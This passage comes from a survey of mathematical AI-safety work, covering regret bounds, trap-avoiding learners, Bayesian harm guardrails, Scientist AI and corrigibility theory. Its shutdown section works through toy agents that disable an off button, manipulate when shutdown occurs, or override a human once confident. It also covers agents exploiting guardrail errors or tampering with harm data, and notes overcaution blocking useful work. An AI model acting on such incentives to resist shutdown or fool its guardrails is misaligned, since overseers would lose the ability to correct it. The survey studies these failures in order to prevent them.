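One application is to worlds with finitely many states where an opponent influences every transition. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, while the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. The guarantee is still modest. Suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, with rewards scaled so that an agent could guarantee itself at most 1 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows an average loss of about 0.7 per episode over a million episodes, and about 0.07 over a hundred million.

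*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem without probabilities, in which the learner predicts a set of labels. The set must contain the label that comes next and must not contain any label that the true hypothesis rules out. For instance, a program that compresses Python code should learn which symbols can legally follow the text so far. For every class of hypotheses, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in $N$ predictions either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to $N$. This theorem assumes finitely many labels, no noise, and a true hypothesis in the class.

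Learning partial descriptions can involve many mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and each of 1,000 hypotheses says that the answer to one particular question is always 1, while every other answer may be 0 or 1. If the learner predicts "always 1" and sees a 0, it has made a mistake and ruled out just one hypothesis. If it predicts "0 or 1", it may be making a mistake that it never discovers. An adversary can force 999 mistakes within a million predictions. In classical learning, where each hypothesis gives a single answer, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses can always limit its mistakes to about 10.

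Neither of these papers gives a fast algorithm. In the group's most recent paper (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak give the first learner for this kind of problem with both $\sqrt{T}$ regret, up to logarithmic factors, and a running time polynomial in the size of the problem. In their setting, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations relate the average outcome to the action. The opponent may choose any distribution over outcomes whose average satisfies these equations.

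The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of action and outcome that fit its experience. It plays the action with the best worst case, with a penalty that gives less weight to outcomes far from the ellipsoid. It keeps playing that action until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement adds about $\lambda$ to the regret, where $\lambda$ is a number the designer sets, and each round adds about $1/\lambda$. Since there are only about $\log T$ enlargements in $T$ rounds, the total is about $\lambda \log T + T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ gives the bound. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a regret of $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

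### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a single precise distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

The main test has two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has none and assumes the worse of the two worlds.

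| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These Bayesian agents always take the action that looks best. Thompson sampling instead acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. This hardly helped when the prior was wrong, and catastrophes still occurred in 64.5% of runs.

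The infra-Bayesian agent clearly did better than the Bayesian, but this result depends on the Bayesian having a very wrong prior. The figures imply that each pull of the better-paying arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian that knows which arm is which should therefore avoid that arm whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%, and a vague prior of 50% would have made it as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up nearly all the available gain. The Bayesian lost 1,000 to catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, an average of about 15 per run, which is less than the 40 that the infra-Bayesian agent gave up by being cautious.

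The same team also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second, smaller prize. Their agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, though it had the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs from the start.

### Objections and replies

An agent that always plans for the worst may be useless. In the example with the two intervals, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing action 2 however often action 1 yields more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an opponent could be making action 1 look good to exploit the agent later. A designer who finds that too cautious can add narrower hypotheses, such as one on which action 1 reliably yields 0.6, and a low-regret learner will take advantage of them if they are true. That is a reasonable reply, but choosing how wide the sets should be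 takes much the same judgement as choosing a prior.

Computation is a harder problem. Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to their setting make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball. This is an ordinary case, since a simplex is the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. They also give an example in which planning is easy once the learner knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard. They think their efficient case lies at the boundary of what is tractable, and call it a small step.

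It is unclear how much the theory adds to classical learning theory. In 2023, Matolcsi judged its general performance guarantees "pretty weak", though plausibly a step towards better ones. Sharper bounds from 2025 and 2026 partly address that criticism, but only for narrow classes of problems.

A commenter on Gelb's post questioned the motivation, arguing that a learner can identify a process that it could never simulate. Suppose a learner must decide whether an unknown function computes the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of points that are all connected to each other) or of the largest independent set (a set of points with no connections between them). Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either, but the learner can ask about a graph of $n$ points that are all connected to each other, where the answer is $n$ for cliques and 1 for independent sets. A reply accepted the example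 but called such cases contrived, and said it is very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The reply is convincing about the universe, but it leaves open how much harm a slightly wrong model does in practice.

No theorem here covers a neural network trained by gradient descent, which is the most serious gap for a safety case. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works, and described three ways the agenda could still matter. Someone might develop such an account and combine it with the theory of agents. The theory might lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning. Or engineers might design practical systems by analogy with algorithms that have proven guarantees, as they did when they based deep Q-learning on the simpler Q-learning. An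 analogy would give a safety case much weaker support than a theorem. CORAL is also working on a theory of how learners exploit the way the world is built from parts, which Kosoy hopes may explain how deep networks generalise.

Kosoy argues that theory is still worth doing because trends measured on today's systems can break. A model may pass some threshold and start to behave quite differently, or developers may switch to another algorithm, and without a theory nobody would predict the change. But Kosoy also told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still decades away. That assumption is much shakier now that a model has improved the main theorem in one of Kosoy's own papers. The group is also tiny. When it appealed for money to hire a third researcher, it reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, and the appeal raised nothing.

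### The four questions

The premise would be that over $T$ steps, the agent's total reward is at most a stated amount below what it could have guaranteed. This would be a premise about safety only if the reward captured what the user wants. All the regret theorems above take the reward function as given. Working out the user's goals is a separate problem, which Kosoy's PreDCA proposal tries to address.

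A safety argument based on these regret bounds assumes that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true, that mistakes are recoverable, and that the agent actually runs the algorithm in the theorem.

Checking the last of these is straightforward for a program written to match the theorem, but nobody knows how to do it for a trained network. Checking whether a hypothesis in the class is true is harder, because observations can show that every hypothesis is false but can't show that one of them will stay true. Developers can't easily measure the regret directly either, because they would need to know the best guaranteed reward.

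A regret bound would rule out persistent bad performance, such as an agent making the same serious mistake for as long as it runs, but not a rare disaster. With rewards between 0 and 1, a regret bound of 1,000 over a million steps allows 1,000 steps that go as badly as possible. Giving disasters a larger penalty in the reward function doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion, as it did in the debate sketch, and still allows 1,000 disasters.

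## Guarantees for learners that must avoid irreversible mistakes

A regret bound is little use if a single mistake can be fatal and the only way to discover this is to make it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions. In the first world, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every time, while action $b$ sends the agent to a state where its reward is 0 forever, whatever it does. In the second world, the actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. If it begins with $a$ with probability $q$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $(1-q)T$ in the first world and at least $qT$ in the second. One of these bounds is at least $T/2$, so over a million steps every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 500,000 in one of the two worlds.

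The state that gives zero reward forever is a trap. Once a learner enters a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time, whatever it does afterwards. Learning theorists usually assume that there are no traps, or divide time into episodes and disregard disasters in earlier ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed this way for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or in flying a spacecraft.

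To avoid traps, the learner must know something before it acts. It can get this knowledge from a person, from using its prior cautiously, or from both.

### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's agent can delegate any choice to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It repeats these steps:

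1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and follow that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check the hypotheses still on the list. If the adviser would never take this action according to any one of them, delegate.
3. Update on what happened, including what the adviser chose, and drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff.

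The check works because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. In the example, the adviser would take only $a$ in the first world and only $b$ in the second. The agent can't be sure that either action is safe, so it delegates. The adviser takes $a$, which rules out the second world, and from then on the agent takes $a$ by itself.

The theorem also assumes that the adviser takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. If the agent plans about $h$ steps ahead, its regret grows at most like $h^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations at most like $h^{1/4}$. For a million steps, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring all other factors. The agent can become far better than its adviser, who may choose almost at random among the safe actions.

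However, the regret bound also grows like $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so it gives no meaningful guarantee until $h$ is larger than roughly $N^6$, which is a million steps for ten hypotheses and a trillion for a hundred. Kosoy expected that other bounds were possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows the agent to consider infinitely many models of the world and does not assume that the environment has a finite number of states. The agent ranks its models by posterior probability (their probability given everything it has seen) and selects the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least $\beta$, say 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst case across the selected models is best.

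Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor act. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it lets the mentor act goes to zero.

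The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu$ be the true world. Now imagine a twin world, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and pays nothing ever after. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can tell the twin from the truth, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. With $w(\mu_E)$ for the twin's prior probability, the result is

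$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. The agent's class of models only has to be rich enough to contain the twin.

This guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the truth becomes probable before the agent takes over. But this can't raise the twin's probability relative to the truth's. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits and each bit halves a model's prior, the twin has about a millionth of the truth's weight. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent must consider models that cover at least 99.999999% of its belief.

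### The Bayesian harm bound

A guardrail can apply similar caution to an agent that somebody else has built. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) described a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit all its data equally well. According to the first, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. According to the second, there is cake on the left and nothing on the right. A robot that settles on the second theory goes left, while one that takes both into account goes right. Bengio's rule at the time was to average the probability of harm over all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and block the action if the average was too high.

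Averaging estimates of harm across theories can give a low number even when one theory predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory. For example, a guardrail might block an agent's proposed action if any such theory gives it more than a 5% chance of causing harm.

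| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The products add up to an average of about 3.6%, so averaging allows the action even though the real chance of harm is 60% if C is true.

Under the new rule, the guardrail considers theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the sum of its own posterior and those of all more probable theories. With $\alpha = 0.1$, B stays because 0.25 is more than $0.1 \times 0.95$, but C drops out because 0.05 is less than $0.1 \times 1$. The highest remaining estimate is 2%, so the guardrail allows the action. With $\alpha = 0.04$, C stays, the highest estimate becomes 60%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

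How small $\alpha$ must be depends on how far misleading data can push down the true theory's posterior. The chance that this posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times the theory's prior is at most $\delta$. If the three theories began with equal priors, the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below $0.05 \times 1/3$, or 1/60. A guardrail with $\alpha$ below 1/60 therefore has at least a 95% chance of keeping the true theory at every step, and as long as it keeps that theory, it cannot underestimate any action's risk. In the example, it would keep C and block the action without anyone having to try it first.

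For independent data from a fixed source, the same paper proves a simpler rule, which uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here, that theory is again C. The rule is valid only once there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

The bound limits the risk of each action, but the total risk over many actions can still be high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of causing harm.

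An experiment tested the guardrails on ten slot machines that explode if they pay out too much. The payouts depended on ten hidden bits, which gave the guardrail 1,024 theories to consider, and each of the 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 steps. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. For values of $\alpha$ in between, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

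With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates were still high enough more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it. The experiment is tiny and doesn't show that the cautious rule beats averaging in practice.

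### Scientist AI

Nobody can list every theory of the real world and compute its posterior, so Bengio aims to train a neural network to approximate the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals, and could serve as a guardrail for systems that do have them. In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

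*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest safety argument so far. It mainly addresses the worry that a network trained to predict might develop hidden goals and so deliberately underestimate harm. Two design choices are meant to prevent this. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain human statements rather than imitate the people who make them. Second, training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions on the world.

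The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. Sort the predictors that random initialisation could produce into bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any band, and $C$ the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Then at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R$$

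If $R$ were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by a million, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, but the bound is useful only if $C$ and $R$ are actually small.

For $R$, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20,000}$ would make them all. They call the number illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one misconception, such as underrating slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and then the share of predictors that make them all might be closer to 1%.

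They concede that tests could refute a claim that $R$ is small but could not by themselves certify it. Random initialisation almost never produces a network with low loss, so simple sampling won't reach the bands that matter most. For $C$, they argue that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors if training never rewards consequences. This is plausible, but it is inferred from what training lacks rather than from measurements of what training does.

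The 2026 argument is also somewhat less cautious than the earlier work. Its guardrail again averages over theories, though with a conservative threshold, and a predictor counts as dangerous only if the exact posterior assigns too much risk to its deployment. If theory C is true but the data favour A, a predictor that accurately reports the average counts as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

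LawZero has published much less on how a Scientist AI performs. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the data pipeline but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. Experiments on LawZero's research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activations. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

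### Where the arguments break

**The truth may have little or no prior weight.** All three learning guarantees need the true world, or the true theory, to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could consider every computable world, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allow theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the truth, but it also gives the truth a smaller share of the prior. A theory that takes 100 bits to write might start with a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and a harm bound with 95% confidence would then need $\alpha$ below $5 \times 10^{-32}$. The guardrail would have to account for almost any theory that predicts disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations instead, much as people imagine what could go wrong without modelling everything.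 Kosoy's later work on infra-Bayesianism also replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones.

**The mentor may err.** Kosoy's algorithm treats whatever the adviser might do as safe, so an adviser who occasionally enters traps can teach the agent to do the same. Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not rule out the mentor causing $E$, and once $E$ has happened, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it. Cohen and Hutter consider it more reasonable to trust a mentor not to cause a complicated disaster by accident than to trust one to recognise it coming and intervene. That is probably right for familiar work, but it is less reassuring when the agent asks for help with something no person understands.

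The harm bound works without a mentor but requires data about harm, which an agent might tamper with. The theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the first successful tampering. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that with a small enough $\alpha$, both theories probably stay in the plausible set until then. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

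**Caution may block useful work.** Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to all unprecedented events, so it covers the first cure for a disease as well as the first catastrophe. They argue that the agent still learns to match its mentor and can surpass it. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads earns twice the reward, the agent learns to favour heads. This shows that the agent can improve on familiar actions, but not that it will find new ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem for the harm bound, because some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data arrives. They suggest adding a mentor to demonstrate safe behaviour, but that would reintroduce the problem of mentors who make mistakes.

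LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that holds for the predictor, the guardrail still has a threshold, and a stricter threshold blocks more of the useful answers.

**Neural networks only approximate a posterior.** The harm bound holds for exact posteriors, and finding the most cautious plausible theory is even harder than estimating a posterior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail allows will tend to find the ones it wrongly allows, so a small average error is not enough. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and withholding predictions when the approximation is poor, but this still requires a way to tell when it is poor.

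A guardrail with a good enough approximation might also have to be as capable as the agent it oversees. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One possible answer is to rely less on the guardrail, and *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one of several partly independent controls.

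### The four questions

A safety case could use these results to claim that, with a stated probability, an agent will never be the first to cause a certain kind of event, or that a guardrail will never underestimate the risk of an action. Kosoy's theorem would support a weaker claim, that the agent's total loss stays small even in a world with traps. A safety case for Scientist AI would use the premise that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals.

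The guarantees assume that a true hypothesis has enough prior weight, that the posterior is exact or has a known error, and, for agents that ask for help, that the person they ask acts safely. Scientist AI replaces some of these assumptions with the claim that $C$ and $R$ are small.

For a small system, such as a machine with a short list of possible faults, engineers could write out the hypotheses, compute the posteriors and check that the program follows the algorithm. They would still have to argue that the list is complete. For a large network, they could compare its estimates with known outcomes, but this is testing again, which is least informative about disasters that nobody has seen.

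These premises would rule out any single fatal step, including the first. They wouldn't rule out harm that builds up from many acceptable risks, so the developer would also need to limit the total risk. They also wouldn't rule out harm that falls outside the chosen definition, except in Cohen and Hutter's case, where the agent avoids almost everything new. A guarantee of this kind seems achievable for a narrow controller. For a general-purpose agent, it would require a way to measure how far a network's estimates are from the posterior on questions where no outcomes are available to check them.

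## Mathematical definitions of an agent that accepts shutdown and correction

An agent that goes wrong despite every precaution is much less dangerous if people can still switch it off. This is trivial with most software, but harder with software that can plan, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Stuart Russell's version of this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

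Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if its programmers press a shutdown button first, which it expects with probability 0.3. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. If it disables the button, it loses 1 point but is sure to finish, so it scores 9. To maximize its expected score, it therefore disables the button, although nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

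Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite such incentives. They study shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and look for a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
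3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or provoke anyone else into pressing it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Their informal definition also requires a corrigible agent to let people modify it, to not deceive them, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

Soares and colleagues would rather remove an agent's incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button than keep its ordinary goal and add penalties for those actions. They argue that the penalized agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have reason to search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

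### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator unless its designers had somehow made it indifferent to being destroyed. Soares and colleagues analyse a version that creates this indifference by compensating the agent when it shuts down. In the example, the right compensation is 10.

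| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |
| Compensation of 10 | $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 = 10$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |

The amount has to be right. With a compensation of 15, leaving the button alone is worth 11.5, but pressing it is worth 14 even if that also costs 1. An agent that could not reach the button might do damage just to make the programmers press it. If the task later becomes worth 20 and the compensation stays at 10, the agent goes back to disabling the button (19 against 17). So the compensation must follow the agent's prospects. If $U_N$ is the normal goal, $U_S$ is a score for shutting down properly and $a$ is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, then a press gives it $U_S + f(a)$, where

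$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. The second cancels whatever it expects to gain or lose by shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that until then it acts exactly as an agent with the normal goal would if it believed nobody would press the button.

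Such an agent gains nothing from a working shutdown button. Suppose the button is broken and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9.9 if it repairs it, so it doesn't repair it. Similarly, if the agent writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it won't give up any utility to make the machines stop on command. A harsher penalty in $U_S$ for runaway machines doesn't help, because the compensation rises by the same amount.

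Soares and colleagues call another problem "managing the news". Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected score of 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. It would value this plan at 10, because it counts only the case without a press, which is heads. It would also want to remove any device that presses the button on heads, or to change the minds of programmers who would shut it down after good news. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they saw the first problem as harder, because an agent that acts exactly as if the button did not exist can't also spend effort on keeping it working.

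Later proposals make more progress in theory. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists six requirements and argues that its agent meets all of them under three formal conditions, given some physical design measures and a cooperative environment. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal into a corrigible one. The method meets the first three and the last of the requirements from Soares and colleagues, and an extension addresses the agents that the AI creates.

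### The off-switch game

Instead of making the agent indifferent, one could give it a reason to want the button. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell consider a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth

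$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

and the robot never loses by it. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth 10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth $8 - 4 = 4$. Deferring is worth 8, because the person would block the action in the bad case.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, and at 100% they are equal. If people make mistakes, deference then disappears altogether. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten:

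| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.89 |

This robot bypasses the person when it is more than about 95% confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the related result that if the person is only boundedly rational, the robot can avoid disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a human veto is just an obstacle to an agent that treats its goal as settled.

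People need an off switch mainly for when a confident robot is wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows in simple cases that an agent with a wrong model of what people might value can violate each of the first four requirements. It concludes that an agent that learns people's values still needs a working shutdown button.

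One solution is to rank obedience infinitely far above the task, so that no degree of confidence could outweigh a shutdown command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses utilities of this kind, treating shutdown as a special case of a robot helping a person, with an explicit command added. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this solution depends on surrounding infrastructure that can handle the sudden stop. The agent may also become obsessed with obedience itself. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use huge resources to check and recheck that it could shut down.

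### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown instructability by an agent's behavior and its results, rather than by the agent's incentives. An agent is shutdown instructable if it shuts down when asked, keeps the person informed enough to ask when shutdown would be beneficial, and causes no harm by shutting down. An agent that obeys every command but hides a chemical leak fails the second condition, and a crane controller that drops its load when it stops fails the third.

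The second condition in particular makes this definition demanding. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker one, under which an agent counts as not resisting if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could stall for a while or improperly influence the decision to shut it down.

Because the definition is about behaviour, evaluators can test whether an agent meets it without access to the agent's internals, and the agent need not maximise any utility function. But whether an agent meets the definition also depends on its user. If a new user never reads the agent's reports, the agent may stop meeting it even though its own behaviour is the same. The definition also allows an agent to annoy its user into switching it off.

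### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks what kind of agent would leave its shutdown button alone, without assuming that the agent maximises a utility function. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

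That leaves only agents with no preference either way, and the second theorem shows that these are rare. It assumes that preferences are complete, which means that an agent with no preference between two options is exactly indifferent. Any slight improvement to one option would then make the agent prefer it. For example, suppose an agent can have a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. If it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

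The third theorem says that patient agents will make sacrifices now to get the outcome they prefer later. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and places no value on a step in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and agents need patience to carry out long projects. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related impossibility for agents that maximise a single reward signal.

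In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these theorems describe what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also mind disobeying. Thornley argues that developers couldn't rely on training an aversion to tampering, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering covered in training, or the aversion might be outweighed when the stakes were high enough. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who tell it to stop.

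Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that dangerous resistance is likely, but a safety case must show that it is unlikely. An agent that obeys because it takes requests as evidence may stop obeying when it thinks it knows better, much like the robot in the off-switch game.

### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences. The agent instead has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to shutdown. When comparing two trajectories of equal length, it may prefer the one with more paperclips. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and improving either one does not create a preference. In practice, it chooses between them at random.

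People have smaller gaps of this kind. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. These preferences are possible, though no single utility scale can represent them.

If the agent chooses at random between lengths, it might seem that it would also toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, every length has some chance, so it can compare its options one length at a time. Here is Thornley's example of an agent that cares only about paperclips and must spend one paperclip's worth of effort to resist:

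| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Given the bottom row, an ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. The POST agent allows it, because that is better at each length and the agent has no preference between lengths. The proof also requires that the agent won't give anything up to change the odds between things when it has no preference among them. For example, you wouldn't bribe an ice cream seller to rig a wheel of flavours if you didn't mind which one you got. A POST agent that meets this condition never gives anything up to make its life longer or shorter, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

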